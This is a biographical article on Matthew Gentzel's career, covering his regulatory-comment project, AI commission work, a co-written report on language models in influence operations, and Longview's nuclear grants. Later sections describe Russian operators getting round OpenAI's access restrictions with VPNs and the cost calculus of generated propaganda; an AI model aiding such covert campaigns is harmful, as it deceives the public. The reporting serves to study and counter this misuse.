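# Matthew Gentzel's career, from national security policy research to Longview Philanthropy

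## Engineering training and a first policy project

Matthew Gentzel is an American policy researcher and a program officer at Longview Philanthropy, where he finds, investigates and recommends grants on nuclear weapons policy. Before that he worked for a federal commission on AI, the US Department of Defense and the AI company OpenAI. Much of his work concerns nuclear deterrence and influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to change a target audience's opinions. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. His first policy project came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good.

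Few dates in Gentzel's career are firm. Forum posts from the time place his first policy project in the summer of 2015, and he was working at Longview Philanthropy by January 2023. The usual source for the jobs in between is Longview's short staff biography, *Matthew Gentzel*, which lists them without years.

The biography also lists, again without dates, a BS in fire protection engineering from the University of Maryland and an MA in strategic studies and international economics from Johns Hopkins SAIS, a graduate school of international affairs. Gentzel spent his first semester of college at the US Air Force Academy, then transferred to Maryland to study engineering. The notes to a March 2024 podcast episode, *Nuclear Security and Policy with Matthew Gentzel*, also list the academy first, followed by fire engineering, AI policy and nuclear security. It is unclear why or in what year he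 left the academy. He helped found a student effective altruism group at Maryland in the summer before his senior year.

### Effective Altruism Policy Analytics

In the fall of 2014, the Maryland group and its counterpart in Washington, DC, began writing public comments to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Public comments are written submissions on a proposed federal rule, and the agency must consider them before issuing the final rule. The members offered their own cost-benefit analysis, hoping to help any regulator who already wanted a more effective policy argue for it.

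Gentzel then turned the experiment into Effective Altruism Policy Analytics (EAPA), which opened on June 1, 2015. He and Emma Atlas, who had just finished a degree in government and politics at Maryland, worked on it full-time, with help from interns and volunteers. *Effective Altruism Policy Analytics*, an index page on the EA Forum, dates the project to June through September 2015.

Comments were appealing because an agency is legally required to consider them and respond to them in its final rule, as the Ethics and Public Policy Center (2024) explained to would-be commenters. Gentzel and Atlas overstated this duty at the launch, when they told readers that agencies must answer every comment. *Writing Adverse Comments* (Cultural Heritage Partners, 2026) describes a narrower duty, under which agencies must answer each distinct argument but need not give an argument more weight because many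 people make it. That still suits a small team with something new to say. By July, EAPA was putting more separate points into each comment because agencies address points one at a time.

Before giving money to the project, donor Ben Kuhn asked Gentzel, roughly, why an agency with its own economists would need the help. Gentzel's team pointed him to past cases in which knowledgeable outsiders had found important things that regulators missed, sometimes because an agency had the capacity for only a partial analysis. Richard Bruns, an economist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who advised the project, gave another example. Farmers' comments on the FDA's produce safety rule had shown where the agency misunderstood their situation, and the resulting changes were so extensive that the FDA had to propose the rule again. Comments can therefore change a rule, but the farmers knew their own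 farms, while EAPA's staff were generalists who had no background in most of the rules they reviewed.

The money came through EA Ventures, a scheme that evaluated projects and recommended them to donors. EAPA was its first recommendation, and *EA Ventures Request for Projects + Update* (2015) puts the sum raised at $19,000. The donors were Kuhn, Matt Wage and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Kuhn covered a third of what the two founders needed to last the summer. He considered the project a cheap experiment that would yield a lot of information. He thought the most likely failure was that the team would finish the summer without knowing whether its comments had accomplished anything, and that is what happened.

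The team searched Regulations.gov, the federal website for proposed regulations, for rules to comment on. It weighed how hard a comment would be to write, whether somebody else would make the same points anyway, how soon feedback might come, and how much was at stake. Gentzel (2015) shared the working spreadsheet in *Effective Altruism Policy Analytics, cooperative documents and feedback*. Each team member first ranked the rules in a separate column, and the team later merged these into one rough ranking. The team also submitted one low-importance comment purely to test feedback.

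A former energy-efficiency consultant who had spent four and a half years writing comment letters replied to that post. The consultant thought the letters had made standards stricter for neglected products such as battery chargers and clothes dryers. But convincing regulators meant testing products, and in some cases tearing them down and rebuilding them to use less energy. This made the work cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while EAPA had $19,000 and no laboratory.

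### What the summer produced

Eight weeks in, the team was finishing about one comment a week, half of what it had planned. Gentzel attributed the bad estimate to the team's experience in the fall of 2014, when the work had gone much faster. Bruns and Matthew Dahlhausen, an engineering graduate student who knew the subject of both rules, were free for eight-hour blocks on weekends that fall. Over the summer, the team had less access to experts and lost many hours finding out whether a comment was worth making. Sometimes the change it wanted was going to happen anyway, or the law ruled it out, or the apparent mistake existed only in the Regulations.gov copy of the rule.

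The team submitted its last comment on September 12, after 15 weeks. Its forum updates don't include a total, but at one comment a week it would have submitted about 15. The team dropped more than ten others after some initial research.

Gentzel posted his closing account on October 27, 2015, according to the EA Forum's index. By then the team knew of only one agency response, to a comment from the 2014 trial. That comment went to the EPA's SNAP program, which reviews substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In one SNAP rule, the Federal Register's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015), the EPA approved five flammable refrigerants for uses such as household refrigerators and vending machines, subject to safety conditions. It is unclear which SNAP rule the 2014 comment addressed. The EPA's reply mentioned the group by name, which shows that someone there had read the comment,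 but not that it changed the rule.

Gentzel and Atlas acknowledged several mistakes. At first, their comments lacked the numbered points and question-by-question answers that suit an agency. They also concluded that sections common in formal federal correspondence, such as executive summaries, don't suit a succinct pitch and add a lot of work to each comment. In a comment on motorcycle helmets, they used the wrong ratio in a break-even calculation, which made the proposed regulation look worse than their own estimate implied, although it still broke even. They also used inconsistent figures for the value of a statistical life, the amount an agency assigns to preventing one death, because they kept finding better sources. Managing people was also draining. Many offered to volunteer occasionally, but only about five were consistently productive.

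The team's main positive lesson was to aim at small programs with obvious technical faults. Expensive policies attract attention, so interested parties on both sides have usually done the research already. On large rules, the team often ended up presenting information without arguing for a particular change. In one comment to the Department of Energy, the team rewrote a ten-line prose description of a funding formula as an equation and pointed out that the formula might not do what the department intended.

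### The housing comment

The team thought its comment on the Housing Improvement Program was the most likely to succeed. Through this program, the Bureau of Indian Affairs pays to repair, replace or build homes for poor members of federally recognized tribes. In areas with no building code, the program applied its own requirements, which the team considered clearly worse than current codes. The team proposed a simpler, less stringent set that would make each house cheaper, so the same budget would house more families. It also suggested better prioritization. As far as the team could tell, nobody else was making these points.

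The team estimated that its changes would roughly double the cost-effectiveness of a $7.7 million program. If only this comment succeeded, the summer would have produced more than $2,500 in housing benefits for every hour worked. The team did not show how it calculated this figure. If doubling the program's effectiveness adds $7.7 million in benefits, the figure implies at most about 3,080 hours of work. The two full-time founders, at 40 hours a week for 15 weeks, would account for 1,200 of those hours. The $2,500 figure applies only if the comment succeeds. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected benefit falls to $250 an hour. One reader objected that a dollar of housing benefit is not a unit of well-being, and suggested that work raising as little as $25 an hour for the Against Malaria Foundation might do more good.

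The Bureau of Indian Affairs revised the program that year, but it is unclear whether the team's comment had any effect. Comments on the proposed rule, *Housing Improvement Program*, were due by March 6, 2015, almost three months before EAPA opened, so the team may have written late or through some other channel. In its final rule of November 2015, the bureau reported 20 written submissions and answered them without naming anyone.

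One change moved the rule closer to EAPA's position. The old rule required at least 120 square feet for a first bedroom, and the new one allows up to 120, so that tribes can build smaller. The bureau declined to act on places without a building code, which EAPA had focused on. When a few commenters asked it to require construction that met appropriate standards for the region, it answered that every housing office should already have a code. The bureau's explanations don't connect any of its decisions to EAPA.

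The team had expected most agency responses to take between 6 and 18 months. Crawford and Gentzel announced in *Transgenic mosquitoes, update Effective Altruism Policy Analytics* (August 2016) that Bruns and Gentzel would search the Federal Register for the responses later that month. The Forum's index has no later post about the project, and there is no public evidence that any of the 2015 comments changed a rule.

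Crawford and Gentzel mainly reported on a newer comment, which Gentzel had helped Tessa Alexanian's team of volunteers send to the FDA. It supported a trial release of genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys, on the grounds that the risks were small and the mosquitoes might offer a new way to fight dengue and Zika. The insects' offspring die unless they get the antibiotic tetracycline, and only 3 to 4% reach adulthood. The one plausible source of tetracycline nearby was a hospital more than 300 meters away, farther than a male of the species typically flies in its life. Fewer than 0.03% of the released mosquitoes would be female, and males do not bite.

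The FDA approved the trial. It had already published a draft environmental assessment of the plan, so the approval is poor evidence that the comment mattered. In 2015 Gentzel had predicted that EAPA would mostly back up good policies that some regulators already wanted.

### Early forum writing

Gentzel used the example of a comment that cannot inform a rule because it arrives after the deadline in *Ethical Reaction Time*, an essay on speed written with Hoskin. The essay's exact date is uncertain, but it refers to 2015 as past, which suggests 2016 or later.

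Gentzel and Hoskin start from the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. They conclude that the moral thinking has to happen beforehand because the bystander would have no time for it, a point people often use to dismiss the puzzle. They recommend working out rules of thumb, practicing them until they are habits, and revising them after seeing how they work. They also recommend building a career that puts a person where hard decisions happen. The essay borrows the military idea of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing course while its opponent is still reacting to the last move. Gentzel and Hoskin like the loop because it includes gathering information, whereas speed alone could hurry someone into an irreversible mistake.

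Readers were not sure this had much to do with ethics. One asked for cases in which a person must make a moral judgment quickly, not just act quickly. Gentzel added the example of the ride-hailing company Uber, which had grown faster than governments could ban it. He thought that was probably good, but he did not want the same to happen with risky technologies in AI and biology. He also added that in 2015 graduate students at Maryland's policy school had offered free research, and no effective altruist organization replied within the month. He took part of the blame because he had told the organizations late. The reader then asked whether the point was just that reacting faster helps with anything, including altruism. Gentzel said it was, but he kept the word "ethical" because people notice such openings only if they are looking for them. He conceded there was probably a better name.

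The objection seems right to me too, since most of the examples concern responsiveness in general, including even salary negotiation. EAPA's summer also shows the risk of haste, because the team sometimes began drafting a comment before realizing it had misread the rule.

Gentzel's comments on autonomous weapons are closer to his later work. They appear under Kyle Bogosian's post *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, which dates from August 20, 2017 at the earliest, because it cites a newspaper article from that day. Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued that effective altruists should not campaign against weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Several readers worried about dictatorship, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on their own people and robots might not. Bogosian answered that ordinary people could get robots too. He added that fighter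 jets and armored trucks already outclass anything private citizens own, and that a medieval man-at-arms was protected against most peasant weapons.

Gentzel replied that jets and armored trucks take several people to operate, all of whom must have some reason to cooperate. Future weapons might maintain and repair themselves, so whoever controlled them would need the consent of far fewer people. The man-at-arms could not have held a town alone against even a modest number of coordinated peasants. But depending on how autonomous weapons develop, "a very small group of people could dominate the world."

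Gentzel agreed with many of Bogosian's other points and did not call for a ban. He wrote that whether such weapons turn out well overall depends on who controls them, how well they are made, and how countries race and adapt. His argument is weakest on self-repair. As long as the machines need mechanics, fuel and spare parts, a would-be ruler still depends on many people, and Gentzel did not estimate when that might change. Elsewhere in the thread, Bogosian accepted that an army of generally intelligent robots could let leaders put down a rebellion without worrying about their soldiers' loyalty, but he thought the prospect too remote to plan around.

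## Work for the AI commission, the Pentagon and OpenAI

Gentzel worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal commission that Congress created in 2018 to advise the government on what AI meant for national security. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, which delivered its final report in March 2021.

The first half of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) covered threats from AI and the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. The second half covered competition over technology, mostly with China. The commission expected adversaries to use AI to collect data on people, find weaknesses in individuals and society, and model how best to manipulate behavior. It argued that human operators could not hold off AI-enabled disinformation without AI of their own.

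NSCAI's *Staff List*, published with the final report, confirms that Gentzel worked there. It lists him among 29 people in research and analysis but gives no individual titles. His biographies call him "a director of research and analysis", but at least two colleagues on the list, Dave Kumashiro and Justin Lynch, also held that title, so it does not imply that he was the head of research. The biographies also name influence operations as one of his subjects.

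### The dispute over malign information

The commission was divided over influence operations at a public meeting in October 2020. According to Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020), the staff wanted the government to go on the offensive against malign information. They proposed a Malign Information Detection and Analysis Center, to be run by intelligence analysts.

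Schmidt supported everything the staff recommended but thought it was probably still not enough, because fake video and text would get worse. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, called the problem one of the key issues of our time. Andrew Moore, the head of cloud AI at Google, wasn't sure the commission should assume it knew how to attack the problem, since nobody could prepare for the next harmful uses. Katharina McFarland, a former assistant secretary of defense, said the commission had no clear definition of malign AI and wanted to map its characteristics first.

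Moore's point arguably favors a detection center, because a team that watches for new operations is most useful when nobody can predict them. McFarland's point is harder to answer, because the analysts would need to know what to look for.

The commissioners voted to drop the topic from that quarter's report and return to it the next quarter. They planned no fourth-quarter report, which left only the final one. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023), which Gentzel co-wrote with five others, noted that the commission's final report made recommendations for integrating the government's efforts against foreign influence campaigns. The 2023 paper still described the US response as fractured, with no single department or agency clearly responsible.

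Nextgov attributes the 2020 proposal to the staff without naming anyone, so it is unclear whether Gentzel helped write it.

### From the Pentagon to OpenAI

Gentzel's biographies also list a post as an analyst for the Defense Department's Innovation Steering Group. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up this group of senior officials in 2021 to coordinate the department's work on new technology and clear obstacles to adopting it. Gentzel can't have joined before then, and he was at Longview by January 2023. His exact dates with the group and what he worked on there are unclear.

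His work for OpenAI is better documented. According to the acknowledgments in the 2023 report, he completed his contributions while contracting for the company and had since moved to Longview. The acknowledgments don't list the contract's dates or the parts he wrote, so the arguments below are attributed to all six authors.

The report came out of a yearlong collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The authors circulated a white paper and then held a two-day workshop in October 2021 with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. One of the experts, John Bansemer, had also contributed to the NSCAI's final report. The authors did further research over the following months and did not present the report as the workshop's consensus.

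They avoided McFarland's problem because their definition of influence operations doesn't depend on AI, or on whether the message is false.

### What the authors expected

"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" examines how language models, AI systems that produce text, might change who runs influence operations, how they run them, and what they publish. Disinformation researchers call these actors, behavior and content.

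Goldstein and colleagues expected the low cost of generated text to attract more propagandists and to help firms that run campaigns for hire. One of their examples resembles Gentzel's first policy project. When Idaho asked for public feedback on changes to its Medicaid program in 2019, a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers in a follow-up survey could not tell them from human comments. Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that if a single student could do this, political actors could too.

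They expected existing tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others, to become cheaper. They also expected new tactics to become possible, including articles tailored to each reader and chatbots that argue with people one-on-one. In a field experiment the report cites, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators. Students wrote half of them, and GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, wrote the rest. On some topics the legislators answered the AI's emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates did not detectably differ.

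A language model could help propagandists write for people whose language or culture they don't know. It could also make their campaigns harder to detect, because investigators often find them through repeated text. Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists plagiarized one another until an editor noticed. A model could have written new articles in seconds.

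The paper also shows when a model saves money. Suppose a writer paid *w* an hour produces *H* posts an hour, so each post costs *w/H*. With a model, a person only reviews posts, at a rate of *R* an hour. If each post costs *c* to generate and a share *p* of them is usable, each usable post costs (*c* + *w/R*)/*p*. When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper if *R/H* is greater than 1/*p*.

If 20% of the posts are usable, for example, a person must be able to read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one for a model to save money. At $20 an hour, someone who writes 10 posts an hour costs $2 a post, while someone who reviews 100 an hour and keeps 20 costs $1 a post. This condition is easy to meet, especially for crude campaigns, and models have become far more reliable since.

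But the calculation covers only the cost of text. A campaign also needs accounts, an audience, and some reason for people to believe it. The authors had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but were unsure exactly how they would be used. The unknowns they listed included whether propagandists would invest in their own models, whether governments would develop norms against using language models for propaganda, and when easy-to-use tools would reach the public.

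### Testing a countermeasure

A propagandist can use a language model in an influence operation only if the model exists, they can access it, they can distribute its text, and the text can sway an audience. The authors surveyed 14 countermeasures for interrupting an operation at these four stages. For example, governments could restrict the chips needed to build models, and AI companies could control who uses their models. Social media platforms could ask for proof that an account belongs to a human, and schools or other institutions could teach people to check what they read.

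The authors put every countermeasure through the same four tests:

- **Technical feasibility:** does the technology exist?
- **Social feasibility:** is the measure politically and legally possible, and do the people who would have to act have a reason to?
- **Downside risk:** what harm could it cause?
- **Impact:** how much would it reduce the threat?

Removing all AI-written text from the internet would have a high impact, for instance, but it fails both feasibility tests.

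Stricter usage restrictions are a good example because the authors wrote from inside the industry that would impose them. An AI company can keep a model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it. It can then ask customers to state their purpose, cut off those who stray from it, limit how much text each one generates, or reject certain requests. These restrictions easily pass the technical test, since some companies already used them.

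Social feasibility is a problem because each company loses customers by being strict, and a propagandist turned away by one can go to another. Restrictions therefore work only if most companies adopt them. OpenAI once made customers submit their intended uses, then switched to a faster, more automated sign-up. Even a strict company would probably accept marketing firms, which have legitimate uses for the model but may also run propaganda for hire.

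The main downside is that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and shut out people who would use the models well. Their impact depends on how much better the restricted models are than the ones anyone can download. Restrictions deny propagandists some savings while the gap is large, but achieve much less if a free model is good enough for propaganda.

Goldstein and colleagues found that none of the countermeasures passed all four tests. They did not endorse any particular one, but suggested combining several. They also acknowledged that some co-authors worked for AI developers, which might have biased their perspective. Any such bias is hard to find in this example, because they plainly state the case against relying on companies' own restrictions.

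### What happened by 2026

The report described a world in which no free online tool produced text of the best available quality at scale, and it left open whether one would appear. OpenAI settled that question by opening ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022, before the report came out in January 2023.

Their expectation about downloadable models, which others can run outside the reach of OpenAI's rules, also looks right. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary of the report, that propagandists would turn to open-source models if companies restricted the most advanced ones. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company whose work closely follows the government's interests. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation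 enters AI-powered era*, the documents indicate that GoLaxy used tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model to create fake personas that adapt their messages to different audiences.

Axios could not verify the GoLaxy documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims. The company allegedly used its personas before Taiwan's 2024 election, but DeepSeek released its first open reasoning model a year after the vote, in January 2025, so the company must have used other tools for any such work. The documents also contain profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. A profile shows interest in a person, but it is much weaker evidence of an attempt to influence them than a message sent to them. Axios does not report how many people the personas reached or persuaded.

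A Russia-linked operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 is better documented. It promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community and claimed an Israeli address on its website. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts and replies, mostly in English, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

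This fits the forecast about language, but the institute's articles don't fit the forecast about long texts. OpenAI sampled 36 of them, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The operators had a tool that could write original articles in seconds, but they may have preferred copying because genuine scholarship made the institute look real. Other texts on the site appear to be machine translations. One called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

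OpenAI's usage restrictions bar access from Russia, but the operators in this case got around them with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Because they were using OpenAI's own service, its investigators could still trace the posts to a much larger operation. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes how OpenAI then shared information with Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. The 2023 report had proposed this kind of cooperation between AI companies and platforms as a separate countermeasure. It would not have worked against a propagandist who ran a downloaded model privately.

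Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, concluded that AI was accelerating such operations without wholly revolutionizing them. That also seems a fair assessment of the forecast, at least for fake institutes, because the operators needed a website, an index and a list of experts before their posts had anything to promote.

### Effects on audiences

For several years, the operations that OpenAI caught mostly failed to attract an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. In a later case that tests the forecast about propaganda for hire, OpenAI (2025) described what looked like a commercial company running covert campaigns alongside ordinary advertising. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025,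 and no post had more than four retweets, but its most popular video had 63,300 views.

Investigators often rate an influence operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. OpenAI put another cluster of accounts, which it called Tech and Tariffs, in Category One, meaning it stayed on one platform with no evidence of spreading further. The Burke Institute operation reached the lower end of Category Three. Its posts typically got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each.

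As of October 2026, these operations can no longer all be described as having a small reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real media outlets published, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

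It is unclear how much of this reach came from AI. The Russian operators ran a front organization called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of the center's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to their superiors. The 2023 paper had predicted that models would remove the need to hire real people, who might get suspicious and expose an operation, but these operators still hired them.

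The operators' own reports are also poor evidence of success. In them, they boasted that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. People who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, and Goldstein and colleagues noted that intelligence agencies have long inflated the impact of their influence operations. OpenAI's separate investigation found that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). If so, the cheap posts covered by the 2023 cost calculation are a less effective way to spread propaganda than stories placed in established media.

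Reach doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. To find that out, researchers need to compare people who saw the material with similar people who didn't, and they rarely can. Goldstein and colleagues cite one such study of American Twitter users in late 2017, before language models were good enough to matter. It found that interacting with Russian troll accounts had no substantial effect on users' political opinions or on how they felt about the other party. The published accounts of the Burke Institute and the Latin American operation include no such comparison.

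## The move to Longview's nuclear program

Gentzel went from OpenAI to Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018. Its staff investigate possible grants and recommend them to wealthy donors, who can also pay into funds that Longview manages. It makes grants through two programs, one on AI and one on nuclear weapons.

Longview started the nuclear program in December 2021, mainly because the MacArthur Foundation was leaving the field. A Longview employee who posts as Kit explained in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (March 15, 2022) that MacArthur's exit would leave many capable people without funding and give new donors a chance to steer the field toward work on the most extreme risks.

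Kit wrote that MacArthur had supplied roughly half of the field's philanthropic money, and gave two estimates. The Peace and Security Funding Index credited MacArthur with 54% of the $51.9 million in nuclear security grants it tracked in 2018, or about $28 million. ORS Impact, an evaluation firm, put the share at 45% of an $81 million field, or about $36 million. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, found that over a longer period, from 2014 to 2020, MacArthur gave about $15 million a year out of $47 million. That is roughly a third, so "half" probably describes MacArthur's bigger years.

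### The job and the missing money

The March 2022 post advertised for someone to co-lead the program with Carl Robichaud. Until August 2021, Robichaud had run the second-largest nuclear security grant program, at the foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York. Longview wanted someone whose skills complemented his, and was especially interested in effective altruists because the job required a strong understanding of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

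Gentzel fits that description. Robichaud had worked in global security since 2001, mostly at think tanks and foundations, while Gentzel came from AI and defense work and had run an effective altruist project. It is unclear whether Longview chose him for those reasons.

The two co-leads were to give away up to $10 million at first, and more if they found enough good opportunities. In December 2022, Longview changed the sum to "to be determined" while it looked for new funders. Longview gave no reason in the update, but Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gave one in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (2024). The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was going to provide about $10 million a year, but the money never came because FTX collapsed in November 2022.

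Todd describes Robichaud and Gentzel as hired and ready to start when FTX failed, so Longview probably hired Gentzel between mid-March and early November 2022. The range is uncertain because Todd was writing 18 months later and gave no dates. The exact date is not public.

Gentzel therefore joined a program that soon had little to spend. According to Todd, the program had about $500,000 to allocate in 2023 and less than $1 million on hand in May 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, had recommended $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's grantmaking, as it recorded in *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. But it then raised its standard for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity, so it did not replace the Future Fund.

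Toma had expected MacArthur's exit to leave a funding gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because she was counting on $10 million a year from Longview. With that money lost, the same calculation gives a gap of nearly $15 million a year.

### Titles and duties

In March 2024, the notes to *Nuclear Security and Policy with Matthew Gentzel* called Gentzel the program's co-lead. Longview Philanthropy also used to describe him that way, and a 2024 version of its profile *Carl Robichaud* described Robichaud as a program officer who co-led the program. By November 1, 2024, Robichaud was the program's director and Gentzel was a program officer, and their current profiles use the same titles. Longview has not publicly explained the change.

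Gentzel investigates grants for the program and still co-manages the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund with Robichaud. According to a biography covering his work at Longview, roughly half of his grantmaking budget goes to nuclear risks from AI and other emerging technology. The subjects he works on include AI-enabled targeting, the use of AI to find and track military targets such as nuclear forces that depend on staying hidden. They also include the manipulation of information and how countries might escalate a conflict today because of what they expect AI to do later.

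The biography doesn't give the size of the budget or break down the other half. Another account of his portfolio at Longview lists measures to help societies withstand a nuclear war and plans for great-power peace that draw on game theory and regional expertise.

### What the fund pays for

The fund focuses on war between the major nuclear powers. Its aims include opposing weapons that tempt a country to strike first, preventing an arms race and keeping conventional wars from turning nuclear. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, it pays for research that officials can use when a political opening comes, training for experts who might go into government, and unofficial talks between rival powers. Its current priorities are the effects of new military technology on deterrence, and arms control after New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals,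 which expired in February 2026.

Longview reports more than 50 nuclear grants, but the fund's total size isn't public. In an account of its 2025 work, Longview says it sends reports on its private funds directly to donors, mainly people giving over $100,000, so it can support confidential or riskier projects. Private reporting makes sense for some diplomacy, but it means outsiders can't add up the fund's grants or tell which ones Gentzel investigated.

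The program's largest early grant predated Gentzel. Longview had already committed $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group, when it advertised the co-lead post. Most of the money was for developing and promoting weapons policies that make escalation to nuclear war less likely. In December 2022, Longview recommended another $15,000 for the group from a fund for smaller donors. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund December 2022 Grants Report* (2022) describes this grant but doesn't name the staff who recommended it.

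More recent amounts are public because Longview now gives some of its money alongside other foundations. In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. According to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025), the members pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years.

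Nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call for proposals. The consortium chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44 million, as set out in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview helped pay for ten:

| Recipient | Subject | Total award | Carnegie's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Wargames on limited nuclear strikes | $680,000 | $385,000 |
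| New America | Halting escalation after a first nuclear strike | $650,000 | $400,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Checking for nuclear warheads in orbit | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modeling the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 | $300,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $487,000 | $350,000 |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating China's nuclear program from open sources | $473,500 | $300,000 |
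| Perry World House | Reducing uncertainty in US-China competition | $385,000 | None |
| Center for a New American Security | Russian opportunism during a second crisis elsewhere | $317,500 | None |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Modeling nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 | None |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | A positive agenda between China and the West | $190,000 | None |

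The consortium did not publish Longview's share of the ten awards, which total about $4.5 million. Carnegie's contributions, listed in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), come to about $2.1 million. Each award also had at least one other funder, so Longview gave less than $2.4 million.

Space appears more often than AI in these titles. Carnegie alone funded the project that relies most openly on AI, an escalation simulation by the peacebuilding group Search for Common Ground. This is consistent with the description of Gentzel's budget, since Longview also makes grants outside the consortium.

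### A grant on AI and nuclear command

The grant with the clearest public connection to Gentzel went to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on technology and national security. The grant concerns nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. These systems are already complex and opaque, and militaries are investing heavily in AI. An AI tool that summarizes warnings or suggests responses could help leaders in a crisis or mislead them when they have only minutes to decide.

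In the Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024), Gentzel said he expected the project's research and wargames to identify which uses of AI might undermine nuclear command and which might improve it. Neither IST nor Longview has published the amount of the grant.

In April 2025, IST brought together people from the military, the technology industry and government policy. The participants found that no existing framework credibly covers how to certify and verify AI in military systems, let alone nuclear ones. They also wanted wargames designed to test how tools that advise commanders perform under pressure.

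Longview then gave the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) more money. IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced four working groups, on competition over AI, the views of different countries, the technology's likely development, and its governance. The groups are supposed to write recommendations for the Pentagon, the National Security Council, other nuclear-armed governments and AI companies. If the plan works, those governments and companies will agree on testing standards and keep human operators involved in nuclear decisions. IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, thanked Gentzel and Robichaud for supporting the work.

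The first phase of the project mainly produced a list of subjects that need more research, although Robichaud had praised IST at the start for offering concrete steps instead of the usual appeals for more research. Such a list may be reasonable for a new problem, and IST also identified a specific gap in certification. But there is no public evidence yet that a government has changed a system or a rule because of the project.

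### Do such grants reduce the risk?

Donors have little independent advice about the fund. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose where to donate, accepts donations for the fund but does not recommend it. Under an earlier policy, the fund would have qualified because Longview manages it, according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*. Giving What We Can now recommends only funds whose grantmakers it has investigated, and it has not yet investigated this one, so the lack of a recommendation is not a negative judgment. *Where should I give to help prevent nuclear war*, an EA Forum post, suggests the fund to donors who want to stay in the nuclear field, and animal welfare and global health charities to donors with other priorities.

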